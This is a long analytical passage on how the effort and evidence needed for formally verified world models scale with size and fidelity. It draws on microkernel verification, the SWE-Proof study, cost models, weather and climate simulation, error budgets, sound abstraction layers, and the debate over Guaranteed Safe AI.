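Verisoft XT, a German research project, tried to verify software one function at a time. Its engineers used a tool called VCC on core parts of PikeOS, a microkernel used in aircraft. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function's contract assumes that the list isn't empty, and guarantees that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is smaller.

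Baumann and colleagues report that effort grew faster than linearly with the number of functions, because the functions shared data structures and parts of the program's state. Growth would have been linear if contracts had kept the functions fully separate. They conclude that specifying and verifying a whole system takes more effort than the sum of its components. Their experience supports a g above 1, but they give no hours from which to estimate how far above.

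Proving things about a single function was manageable, and complicated algorithms caused less trouble than the team had expected. Deciding what to put in each contract was the hard part. PikeOS consists of many simple functions that work on the same data, so writing one contract meant thinking about several functions at once. As with the heater and the tank, each guarantee had to be neither too weak nor too strong. When a proof failed, VCC gave feedback only on the function it was checking, even if the problem was in another function's contract. For these reasons, Baumann and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for large software systems.

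The documentation wasn't complete enough to write the contracts from either. According to the PikeOS manual, one operation changes a running task's priority and returns the previous priority. But another task can interrupt this operation and change the priority partway through, so the returned value may not be the one a reader of the manual would expect. The engineers had to work out this case, which the manual omitted, before they could write a correct contract.

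In some ways a world model is more like PikeOS than seL4. The seL4 team wrote their kernel from scratch and could simplify its design to make the proof easier, but the Verisoft engineers had to take PikeOS as it was, just as someone modelling an economy has to take the economy as it is. PikeOS also kept changing while they worked. At first the engineers copied every change into the version they were verifying, which took time away from the proofs, and later they stopped updating it. Freezing a model of an economy would save work in the same way, but its proofs would soon be about an outdated version of the economy.

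The amount of contract text suggests slower growth. For parts of the PikeOS memory manager, engineers wrote five lines of contracts and other annotations per line of code. The ratio was at most three for Microsoft's Hyper-V, which has about 100,000 lines of code and is roughly ten times as large as PikeOS. It was also about three for a much smaller research system. These figures fit the linear case, in which each function has its own contract of limited size. However, they count only the finished text, and Baumann and colleagues report that much of the effort went into contracts that engineers later threw away.

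### SWE-Proof and the size of the surroundings

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested modelling only the part of a program that matters for a claim, using 500 real bug reports from Python projects. For each report, AI agents wrote a formal specification of the correct behaviour, a repaired version of the code, and a proof that the repair meets the specification. The agents modelled only the functions that the repair changed. Ma and colleagues considered it infeasible to specify and verify all of the surrounding code. Where the modelled functions called other code, an agent could replace that code with an axiom, a contract that the proof assumes without proving. An axiom may be a sound overapproximation of the code it replaces.

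They then repeated the exercise on 266 tasks with much larger repairs, averaging 146 changed lines instead of 14. Under Nagini, one of the three verification tools they used, the average number of functions that an agent had to model fell slightly, from 1.41 per task to 1.22. The average time to check a proof rose only from 25.8 to 29.4 seconds, and it fell with the other two tools. Most of the extra lines did not affect the behaviour that the task was about. Checking time followed the amount of behaviour in the model rather than the amount of code, but the few functions that mattered became harder to find.

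The checking times cover only successful tasks. For 22 of the 266 tasks, no tool could produce a verified repair, because the change didn't affect any value the program computes. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code.

The same bug can also have several correct specifications, which describe different amounts of its surroundings. One of the bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites. After deleting a single record from a database, the program should have cleared the record's identifier from memory, but didn't. The repair took one line. The specifications for the three tools differ as follows:

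- **Nagini:** the model includes a database that may refuse to delete the record. If it refuses, the program must leave the object in memory exactly as it was.
- **Velvet:** the number of deleted rows is simply an input, and the specification leaves open how the database works.
- **Lean:** the model has groups of records, and the proof holds for every possible rule about which records qualify for fast deletion.

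Each specification rules out the original bug, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others. The table compares the tools on all 500 tasks.

| | Median length of specification (lines) | Average time to check (seconds) | Axioms about surrounding code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagini | 151 | 25.8 | 264 |
| Lean | 107 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Velvet | 100 | 6.0 | 80 |

Nagini's specifications describe the most about how a program changes its memory, and they take the longest to check. This suggests that modelling more of the surroundings makes checking slower, but the three tools also use different languages and check proofs in different ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the surroundings from that of the tool. A cleaner test would use one tool and vary only how much of the surroundings the specification describes.

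#### Specification is still the bottleneck

Ma and colleagues also measured how much a correct specification helps an AI model fix bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85 percent of the 500 bugs without a specification and about 95 percent when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one.

The specifications it wrote were usually correct about the functions they covered, but many covered too few. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56 percent of the specifications passed an audit, and 42.5 percent failed because they left out part of the behaviour that the bug report required. The auditors were also AI models, so these percentages are less certain than the proof results. A proof checker can't detect the equivalent mistake in a world model, which would be leaving out a module that affects safety.

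Guarding against such mistakes produced far more text than writing the specifications did. For the 500 bugs, the project released 3.54 million lines of specifications, proofs, tests and audit records, or about 7,000 lines per bug, including a version of each specification in structured English. Most of this material consists of attempts to find errors in the specifications, along with the results of those attempts. Establishing that the proofs prove the right thing takes much more work than checking them, which takes seconds.

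### Exponents for ordinary software

Companies have long estimated the cost of software that nobody intends to verify. One widely used method is COCOMO II, which Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000 and fitted to records of completed projects. Leaving aside adjustments for things like the skill of the programmers, it estimates effort as

effort = A × sizeᴱ

where A is a constant and E plays the role of g. E is 0.91 plus an amount that depends on five ratings of the project, such as how familiar the team is with this kind of software, how well its members work together, and how early they settle the main design decisions. It ranges from 0.91 for the best ratings to about 1.23 for the worst, and is about 1.10 for average ones.

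If the bottling plant model takes 0.4 person-years, a model of the economy would take 10,000 person-years at an exponent of 1.10. The best ratings give 1,700 and the worst give 33,000. All three estimates are far below the 40 million that an exponent of 2 would give. The exponent for the worst ratings is close to the 1.15 to 1.2 that came from Italian invoices and other records of trade between firms.

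COCOMO II probably understates the growth for a formal model. Programmers can release ordinary software without considering every way its parts might interact, then fix the problems users find, but a proof has to cover all of those interactions in advance. The quadratic law probably overstates the growth for a model that engineers can divide into small statements. The true exponent may well lie between the two, but nobody has measured it on verified projects of different sizes.

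### How a factory or a market differs from code

People who verify software can read the whole system they are describing and run it as often as they like, which the makers of a world model cannot do. Ma and colleagues compared their models with the repaired Python code on 129.8 million generated inputs and found no disagreements. Nobody can run a market millions of times to check a model of it, and a factory owner would not let engineers test a model by overheating the rinse tank in every possible way.

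Software proofs rest on some assumptions about the physical world. The seL4 proofs described in 2014 assume that the hardware and a small amount of unverified code work correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, stating these assumptions greatly reduces the work needed to trust the system, because people have to examine only a few small, specific points. In a model of a factory, the behaviour of the physical equipment is most of what the model has to describe, so modellers can't put it on a short list of assumptions.

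One verified system, Tokeneer, did include a model of its surroundings. The US National Security Agency commissioned it as a demonstration, and it checks people's fingerprints and security tokens before unlocking a door. Its specification has 36 variables for the system itself and only 11 for the real world, which here means devices like the door latch and the fingerprint reader. Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification*, translated this specification into another language, and a program then proved all 523 resulting claims automatically. This is encouraging for small models of well-understood devices, but in a world model the surroundings would account for most of the variables, and many of them would be harder to describe than these devices.

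Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who verify software and analysed 29 of the interviews in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*. Eleven said that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined, or that it is of limited use when they aren't. Four said that it is better suited to software that doesn't change much. Developers can decide when to change a program, but a world model can become outdated without anyone changing it, because machines wear out and customers change their habits.

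The software records are therefore better evidence of what authoring and proof cost than of what data gathering and validation cost. The seL4 team could read their kernel's behaviour from its source code, whereas someone modelling a bottling plant has to measure how fast the heater warms the water.

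## What higher fidelity costs

Someone who measures how fast the heater warms the water also has to decide how accurate the measurement needs to be. The work needed to improve accuracy depends on what limits the model. Its grid may be too coarse, it may be based on too few measurements, or it may combine conditions that should be modeled separately. Or the model may already be accurate enough, but its makers lack evidence that its errors are rare.

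### Finer grids

Models of water, air and heat usually divide space into cells and move forward in small steps of time. If each cell is half as wide, the model needs twice as many along each of three dimensions, or eight times as many in total. The time steps also have to be half as long, because information must not cross two cells in one step, as *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) explains for weather models. Halving the cell width therefore multiplies the computation by 16:

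computation ∝ (1 / cell width)⁴

Climate modellers have measured three of this law's four factors of two. In *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2* (2025), the computation needed for a global atmosphere model grew with the third power of the resolution, down to a spacing of 1.3 kilometres. This exponent covers only the two horizontal dimensions and the time step. Ideally the vertical layers would become thinner too, which would add the fourth factor. At a spacing of one kilometre, each layer of a global model has about 510 million cells, according to *Earth Virtualization Engines* (2023). Kilometre-scale models are now feasible, since Météo-France simulated 124 years at 2.6 kilometres with about 2 percent of its annual computing budget (*Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*, 2026).

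The computation needed to halve the error depends on the numerical method. With a simple method, the error is proportional to the cell width, so halving the error takes 16 times the computation. With many standard methods, the error is proportional to the square of the width, so the cells need to be only about 30 percent narrower, which takes four times the computation.

### More measurements and more conditions

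The random error in an average of n independent measurements is proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Suppose a market module needs the probability that a customer reorders within a month, and the true value is near one half. Estimating it to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 9,600 observations. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 960,000. More data reduces only random error, so it doesn't correct for a thermometer that always reads one degree too low.

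One average is rarely enough, because behaviour depends on conditions. If an engineer divides the range of each of d variables into pieces of relative width ε, the number of combinations is

(1/ε)ᵈ

Dividing the range of the rinse tank's temperature, flow and water level into steps of 1 percent gives a million cells. With ten variables there are 10²⁰ cells, too many for anyone to measure what happens in each, and halving the step size multiplies that number by 1,024.

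Prediction can often avoid this growth. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that forecasting the weather from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster finds the most similar past weather and predicts that whatever followed it will happen again. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. They fit a smooth function through the data and learn from similar events in other regions, so they don't need a past example of every condition in every place.

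To rely on that smoothness in a proof, someone has to establish a bound on how fast the behaviour can change between measured conditions, and the bound has to hold even where there are no data. Learned weather models have had trouble forecasting unprecedented extremes, a kind of failure that a later section covers.

### Evidence about rare failures

Suppose a machine runs N independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

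p ≈ 3/N

The failure rate is therefore at most about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. For example, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can only rule out rates above about 3 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The rule of three gives a weaker bound of three failures per million miles, at 95 percent confidence. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 percent confidence takes three million miles without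 a failure, or about 4.7 million with one. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result may stop holding if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

The table compares the cost laws.

| What gets smaller | Cost of halving it | Cost of making it ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Cell width in space, with the time step | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| Random error of an average | 4 times | 100 times |
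| Width of the pieces, 3 variables | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Width of the pieces, 10 variables | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Upper bound on a failure rate | 2 times | 10 times |

The cost of evidence about rare failures grows the slowest with fidelity, but it can still be the largest. A 1 percent error is often good enough for a temperature, whereas a safety claim may require showing that the failure rate is one in a million or less.

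### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every T days, a forecast stays useful for

T × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

days. Halving the initial error adds only T days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the common belief that weather forecasts can't reach past two weeks to a 1966 study that found a doubling time of five days. With that doubling time, and four times the data for each halving, a forecast that reaches 30 days further needs 4⁶ = 4,096 times as much data.

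The atmosphere seems to be worse than this, because smaller errors grow faster. In the physics-based models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it can put a fixed limit on the horizon. If successive halvings of the initial error add four days, then two, then one, and so on, the total gain can never exceed eight days. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that a tenfold reduction in today's initial errors would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. If errors doubled steadily every five days, the same reduction would add about 17 days to the present horizon.

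Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 by GraphCast, a learned weather model, to match the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill lasted to 33 days. But they needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, and it is not known whether anyone could find them in advance. When they gave the same conditions to a different learned model, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

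More detail can even make a learned model's forecasts worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested four versions of the model Pangu-Weather, which move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The one-hour version behaved most like a physical atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The researchers attribute this to the fast, small-scale processes through which errors grow. A model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of these processes without reproducing the error growth.

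Chaos rules out precise long-range forecasts, but many safety claims don't need them. If the tank's temperature fluctuates unpredictably between 38 and 42 degrees, it never reaches 50. The next section covers models that keep only such bounds.

### Dividing an error budget among modules

*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) discusses a precise version of the first section's rule for model errors that build up over many steps. If two models match step by step except for a probability of at most ε, the probabilities they give for any event within k steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Some pairs of models differ by exactly this much, so a tighter limit requires knowing more about the system. The limit is close to useless for long horizons. With an ε of one in a thousand, it is 63 percent after 1,000 steps and over 99 percent after 5,000.

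Tasks that end soon allow a better bound. Spork and colleagues bound the error in the probability of ever reaching a goal by ε times the expected number of steps until the system either reaches the goal or can no longer do so. If filling a bottle takes 30 steps on average and ε is again one in a thousand, the error is at most 3 percent, even if some bottles take much longer.

The rule for steps extends to modules, although Dalrymple and colleagues don't make this calculation. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. This is called the union bound. With m modules, n steps and a permitted total risk of δ, it is enough if each module is wrong at each step with probability at most

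ε = δ / (n × m)

Suppose the permitted risk is 1 percent over 1,000 steps, and engineers validate each module separately by watching it until the rule of three gives a low enough bound. Each module then needs 3/ε steps without an error, so the total for all modules is

m × 3nm/δ = 3nm²/δ

| | Modules | Permitted error per step | Module-steps in total | Years of observation at one step per minute |
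|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling plant | 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 11 |
| Supply chain | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹² | 1,100 |
| Economy | 200,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 114,000 |

The total grows with the square of breadth, because when there are a hundred times as many modules, each must also be watched for a hundred times as long. Even the plant would need 11 years of error-free records from every machine to support a guarantee that lasts less than 17 hours. These totals give 95 percent confidence in each module's bound separately. For all the bounds to hold together with that confidence, the plant needs twice as many steps and the supply chain about 3.5 times as many.

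Other costs can grow faster. If a module's cost is proportional to 1/εᵖ and its permitted error ε shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the scaling exponent g is 1 + p. For rare failures, p is 1, which gives the exponent of 2 in the table. For the random error of an average, p is 2, so g is 3 if a claim depends on the sum of all the modules' errors and those errors might all point the same way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and g is 2. Many measured quantities don't share an error budget. For example, when every tank has its own temperature limit, a one-degree error in one tank doesn't reduce another tank's margin.

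### Ways to avoid quadratic growth

The calculation assumes that the permitted risk stays at 1 percent however wide the model is. People might accept more accidents across an economy than in one plant, and if the permitted risk grew in proportion to m, the total would grow only linearly. But a probability can't exceed 1, and 1 percent for the plant would mean 100 percent for the supply chain, so the specification would have to limit the number of accidents per year instead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "societal risk curve", which sets how often accidents of each size may happen. Such a curve could allow more burst bottles in a larger economy, but presumably not more collapses of its whole electricity grid.

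Engineers can also pool the records of identical modules. If all 100 plants in the supply chain use the same 20 kinds of machine, the records of 100 heaters count toward one bound. The total falls from 1.2 × 10¹² module-steps to 1.2 × 10¹⁰, and the engineers again need 11 years of records instead of 1,100. This works only if the heaters behave alike, and a heater in a plant with hard water may wear out sooner than the others.

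Testing the whole system together also removes the square. Engineers could run all the modules until they complete 300,000 steps without any of them departing from the model. That supports the same guarantee at any breadth and takes 208 days at one step a minute. But the result covers only that combination of modules, so changing one may require a new test. If each of the economy's 200,000 modules changed once in ten years, there would be about 55 changes a day, and no test would finish before a module changed. A wider system also has more places where an error can spoil the run, so its modules still have to be more accurate for the test to succeed.

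Physical theory can replace many trials. Mixing two amounts of water below 50 degrees never gives water above 50, so nobody has to watch the rinse tank for 11 years to confirm it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Better steel and regular inspections probably helped too. Engineers still need evidence that the theory applies, for instance that an electrician wired the thermostat as the drawing shows. Theory saves the most trials for machines and the fewest for customers and markets, where no theory is nearly as reliable as the physics of heat.

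### How much fidelity a specification needs

The real rinse tank never gets above 42 degrees. If the bottles deform at 60 degrees, the model of the tank can be off by almost 18 degrees and still correctly predict that they won't deform, but if they deform at 45, it has to be within 3 degrees. When random measurement error is the only source of error, meeting the tighter limit takes 36 times as many measurements.

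In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) compare several standards for simulators. The strictest requires the right probability for every sequence of events under every policy (a rule for choosing actions). Such a simulator could be used to answer any question about the system, but nobody can build one for a large system. A much weaker standard requires only the right value for the best achievable result. A simulator that meets it can still be completely wrong about every other course of action, so it isn't necessarily safe to use. Dann and colleagues prefer an intermediate standard, which requires the simulator to predict how well each relevant policy would do.

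A room in which a television shows static illustrates the difference. A simulator that leaves out only the static is poor by the strictest standard, since it fails to predict most of what a camera would record, but perfect by the intermediate standard, because the static doesn't affect the result of any policy.

### How optimisation exposes errors

How much fidelity the model needs depends on whether engineers use it to choose the AI system's actions. If they do, the search for good actions also finds the model's mistakes. Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

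Suppose a model wrongly approves one unsafe plan in 10,000. A person who proposes ten unsafe plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of getting one approved. A search program that generates a million unsafe plans will get about 100 approved, and it will choose one of those 100 if they look more profitable than the safe plans.

A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually does better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a system can vary its policy by arbitrarily small amounts, any model that treats two policies as equal when they aren't is exploitable, unless it ranks all policies equally. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and the reversals it guarantees may be too small to matter.

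The paper therefore also gives a condition under which the model and reality never disagree about a pair of policies by more than a chosen tolerance. When each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, a simplified form is

horizon < √(tolerance / model error)

Here the horizon is roughly how many steps ahead the system plans, and the model error is the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities for any state and action. With a tolerance of 1, the model error must be below one in 10,000 for a horizon of 100 steps and below one in a million for 1,000 steps. The permitted error shrinks with the square of the horizon because a longer plan has more steps where the model can be wrong, and each mistake can affect the rewards of every later step. If the tolerance is a fixed share of the total reward, the permitted error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the horizon, as in the error budget.

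This result and the error budget both need a limit on the model's error in every situation the AI system can bring about. Trials don't easily provide that limit, because they measure the model's error under the policy running at the time. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, a fixed simulator fails most often in the states a changed policy visits. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, whose policies may learn to exploit a world model's biases instead of finding actions that work in reality. After a large change of policy, the bottling plant's 11 years of records might provide little information about the situations the new policy creates.

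In an economy, people also respond to the policy. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that rules derived from an estimated model can fail once people adapt to them. A pricing system judged safe on last year's data might fail because customers have learned to time their orders around it.

One remedy is to gather data where optimisation would do the most harm. Dann and colleagues train the simulator against an opponent that looks for the policy whose simulated and real results differ most, and collect more data about the situations that policy visits. In their experiments on control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation did almost as well as possible in the real environment. The engineers of a bottling plant would have to collect such data more carefully, since a policy that reveals an error in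 the heater model might overheat the tank.

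## Replacing detail with abstraction layers

Engineers can avoid some of the work that fidelity adds by replacing a detailed model with a smaller one that gives only bounds. The rinse tank already has such a model, which allows any temperature below 50 degrees. If the same replacement works for a plant, then for a region of plants, and then for groups of regions, nobody has to reason about 200,000 modules at once.

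### Sound abstraction with probabilities

The first section gave the condition for a sound small model in a simplified form without probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues state it more generally. Take any detailed state of the world. One can let the detailed system take a step and then translate the result into coarse terms, or translate the state first and then let the coarse model take a step. The abstraction is sound if translating first allows everything that stepping first can produce. In symbols, with

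f : X → ΔX, a : X → PA, g : A → ΔA,

the condition is

f # a ⪯ a # g

X is the set of detailed states, and ΔX is the set of probability distributions over them, so f gives the probability of each next detailed state. A is the set of coarse states, and g is the coarse rule. PA is the set of all subsets of A, so a lists every coarse state that may represent a given detailed one. # means "and then", and ⪯ means the right side allows everything on the left.

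Suppose the heater's chance of failing on a given day is 0.5 percent in winter and 1.5 percent in summer. A coarse model that ignores the season and gives 1 percent is right on average but unsound, because it understates the summer risk. A sound model either tracks the season or allows any chance from 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

Sound abstractions can be stacked. In the simplified notation, let α₁ and G₁ be the labels and the rule of the plant layer, and let α₂ and G₂ be those of the region layer above it. If each layer is sound for the one below, then

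α₂(α₁(F(x))) ⊆ α₂(G₁(α₁(x))) ⊆ G₂(α₂(α₁(x)))

The region model is therefore sound for the machines, although nobody has compared it with a machine.

### From 20 machines to one contract

For the bottling plant, engineers could build one layer as follows.

1. Choose what the rest of the supply chain needs to know about the plant: whether it has power, what arrives, and how many pallets leave. The temperatures and conveyor speeds disappear.
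2. State the assumptions. The voltage stays within its limits, and enough bottles, caps and juice arrive for 100 pallets a day.
3. Find the highest possible output. The filler is the slowest machine, and it fills 100 pallets if it runs for 24 hours.
4. Find the lowest possible output. The machines' contracts allow at most 144 minutes of stoppages a day in total. That is a tenth of the day, so the filler still fills 90 pallets.
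5. Write the contract: given power and inputs, the plant ships 90 to 100 pallets a day.

The supply chain model now needs one rule for the plant instead of 20 modules. If the owner buys a new filler and the engineers confirm that output stays between 90 and 100 pallets, everyone else's proofs remain valid. The contract doesn't cover power cuts, so the model needs another rule for them, such as output between 0 and 100 pallets.

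The new layer also limits which claims people can make. Because it leaves out temperature, it can't express the claim that bottles never deform, so the engineers have to prove that in the plant model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model may make a specification easier to state and verify, but its predictions may be less accurate.

### Counting the layers

Suppose every summary covers 20 models from the layer below. The economy's 200,000 modules then need 10,000 plant summaries, 500 summaries of groups of plants, and 25, 2 and 1 in the layers above. That makes 10,528 summaries, or about 5 percent more models than the modules alone. With N modules and groups of size k, the total number of models is about

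N + N/k + N/k² + … < N × k/(k − 1)

Even if each group had only two members, the layers would at most double the number of models. This is the main argument that the cost of a wide model can grow almost linearly, with a scaling exponent g close to 1.

The argument counts models, though, and a summary of a region may take more work than a summary of a plant. Suppose each summary takes r times as much work as one in the layer below. There are k times fewer of them, so the whole layer takes r/k times as much work. If r is less than k, the layers shrink and the total stays linear. If r equals k, every layer takes the same amount of work and the total grows as N log N. If r is greater than k, the top layers dominate and

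g = log r / log k

The value of r depends largely on how many links leave each group. Suppose half of the links that leave any model end at another member of its group. A group of 20 then has 10 times as many outgoing links as one of its members. If the work is proportional to the number of links, r is 10, and all the layers together take at most twice as much work as the modules. But if the work grows with the square of the statement's size, as proofs did in the software that Matichuk and colleagues studied, r is 100 and g is about 1.54.

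Engineers can keep r low by merging links, for example by adding a region's deliveries into one total. This keeps the summaries short, but each one discards information about the layer below, so the bounds get wider.

### How bounds widen

If 100 plants each ship 90 to 100 pallets a day, together they ship 9,000 to 10,000. This range is sound because it covers even a day when every plant ships only 90.

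That day may be extremely unlikely. If each plant's output is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 100 pallets, its standard deviation is about 2.9 pallets. If the plants vary independently, their good and bad days partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 2.9 × √100 = 29 pallets. A statistical range of two standard deviations either side of the average runs from 9,442 to 9,558, about a ninth of the width of the sound range. For 10,000 plants, the sound range is 87 times as wide as the statistical range.

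The narrow range can't replace the sound one, because the total falls outside it on about 17 days a year even if its assumptions are true. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safer range without assuming that all outputs are equally likely. If the plants are independent and their average total is 9,500, the total stays within 270 of that average on all but one day in a million. But both calculations are valid only if the plants are independent. If a heat wave slows every plant to 91 pallets, the total is 9,100, which is 14 standard deviations below the average and practically impossible under the first calculation's assumptions.

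In a chain of stages, losses compound. If juice passes through ten stages and each delivers 95 to 100 percent of what it receives, the share that reaches the end is between 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) and 100 percent. If the losses are independent and uniformly distributed, the share would usually be between 70 and 85 percent. In a feedback loop, the range can widen on every pass. If it widens by 5 percent each time, it is about 130 times as wide after 100 passes.

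Whether this matters depends on the specification. The range of 9,000 to 10,000 pallets is enough to prove that shops receive at least 8,500, but it isn't enough to prove that they receive at least 9,200, even if the plants have never shipped less than 9,400.

### Tightening the bounds

Some of the lost precision comes from treating each quantity separately. Suppose two warehouses share a stock of 100 pallets. Each may hold from 0 to 100, so the separate ranges allow a total of 200. Adding the constraint that the two amounts sum to at most 100 rules out the impossible totals.

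Miné (2007), in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, gives a method for keeping such relations when a program computes bounds on the variables of another program. It records limits of the form

±x ± y ≤ c

for every pair of variables x and y. With n variables, the memory grows as n² and the time as n³, whereas a list of separate ranges grows only as n. Ignoring constant factors, 200,000 variables would take 8 × 10¹⁵ steps, or about three months at a billion steps per second. If the program applies the method only within groups of 20, the 10,500 or so groups take about 84 million steps. But it then loses any relation between variables in different groups, unless a higher layer records it.

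Tightening can also mean going back to the detailed model. Suppose the engineers find that cleaning causes most of the stoppages, and that a plant ships 90 to 94 pallets on a day when it is cleaned and 96 to 100 on other days. If the firm never lets more than 30 of its 100 plants clean on the same day, the plants together ship at least 30 × 90 + 70 × 96 = 9,420 pallets a day. This proves the claim about 9,200, but it requires one extra variable, the number of plants being cleaned.

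The repair was simple because one firm sets the cleaning schedule. If the plants belonged to 100 firms, all of them might clean on the same day, and the lower bound would stay at 9,000. Each further claim may also need its own variable, such as the age of the filler or the supplier of the caps. After enough repairs, the summary contains most of the detail it was supposed to replace.

### The dispute over useful bounds

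Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find bounds that are both sound and tight enough to use. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used Python testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model replaces the problem of showing that an AI system is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches a partly unknown reality. He would rather developers spent the time asking directly what might go wrong.

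In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that models of the physical world can be good enough, and expects proofs to apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers proved that its onboard software was free of certain errors, but proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. He also argues that a useful model would need detailed data about the world's initial state.

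Ammann, who later wrote ARIA's second thesis, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a safety proof needs an accurate model, meaning one whose statements are all true, but not an exact one. The rinse tank's bound of 50 degrees is accurate in this sense. Such a bound doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions either.

Ammann's example of a simple model that works is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. She says the developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the result was good enough to beat most people, but she acknowledges that the approximation's error has no certified limit. The robot is evidence that leaving out detail can preserve performance, but it doesn't show that anyone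 can prove the bounds a safety claim needs. Ammann would rely on a runtime monitor to detect when the approximation fails.

Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation, which checks every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejects the virus if any pair might let it in. The number of checks is the number of kinds of viral protein times the number of kinds of surface protein, however many cells a body has. Ammann points out that the method would also reject some useful gene therapies, since a sound overapproximation usually rules out some safe cases. But the method is sound only if its model of each pair of proteins is sound, and biology may not be advanced enough for that. Hatfield-Dodds notes that scientists still don't know what much of the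 genetic material in the human body does.

#### The critics' case in the plant

The bottling plant example partly supports both sides. The contract of 90 to 100 pallets assumes that stoppages never exceed 144 minutes a day, but a forklift may hit the filler and stop the plant from shipping anything. A bound that covers every such accident is 0 to 100 pallets, or 0 to 10,000 for 100 plants, which is the kind of sound but useless result the critics expect.

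But the engineers can keep the narrow contract and treat breakdowns separately. Suppose records show that each plant breaks down on at most one day in 1,000. A supply chain model that allows for three broken plants at a time still guarantees 97 × 90 = 8,730 pallets. If breakdowns are independent, four or more plants are broken on the same day only about once in 750 years. Without independence, the engineers can conclude from the same records only that four or more are broken on at most 2.5 percent of days, or about nine days a year. Using the 750-year figure therefore requires evidence that the plants don't share a cause of failure.

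Hatfield-Dodds is right that this moves the problem into the assumptions, but for a supply chain that helps. Engineers can use maintenance logs to check how often plants break down and whether they tend to break down together, but they couldn't check a general claim that the supply chain is safe this way. For an economy, the assumptions would cover what millions of people will do in unfamiliar conditions, and may be no easier to check than the original claim.

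Ammann considers the method best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains. She considers it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable. She concedes that engineers have so far verified only simpler systems than the ones her programme needs, and that this took a great deal of labour. She hopes to extend the method to more complex systems largely by using AI tools to build models.

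In a written reply to the essay, Hatfield-Dodds rejected the idea that sound overapproximations could be both feasible and informative, and asked for a demonstration instead of more argument.

### People as lists of possible actions

Another critic, who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid modelling psychology by using the nondeterministic lists of behaviours described in the first section, and they add that some of the behaviours may involve chance.

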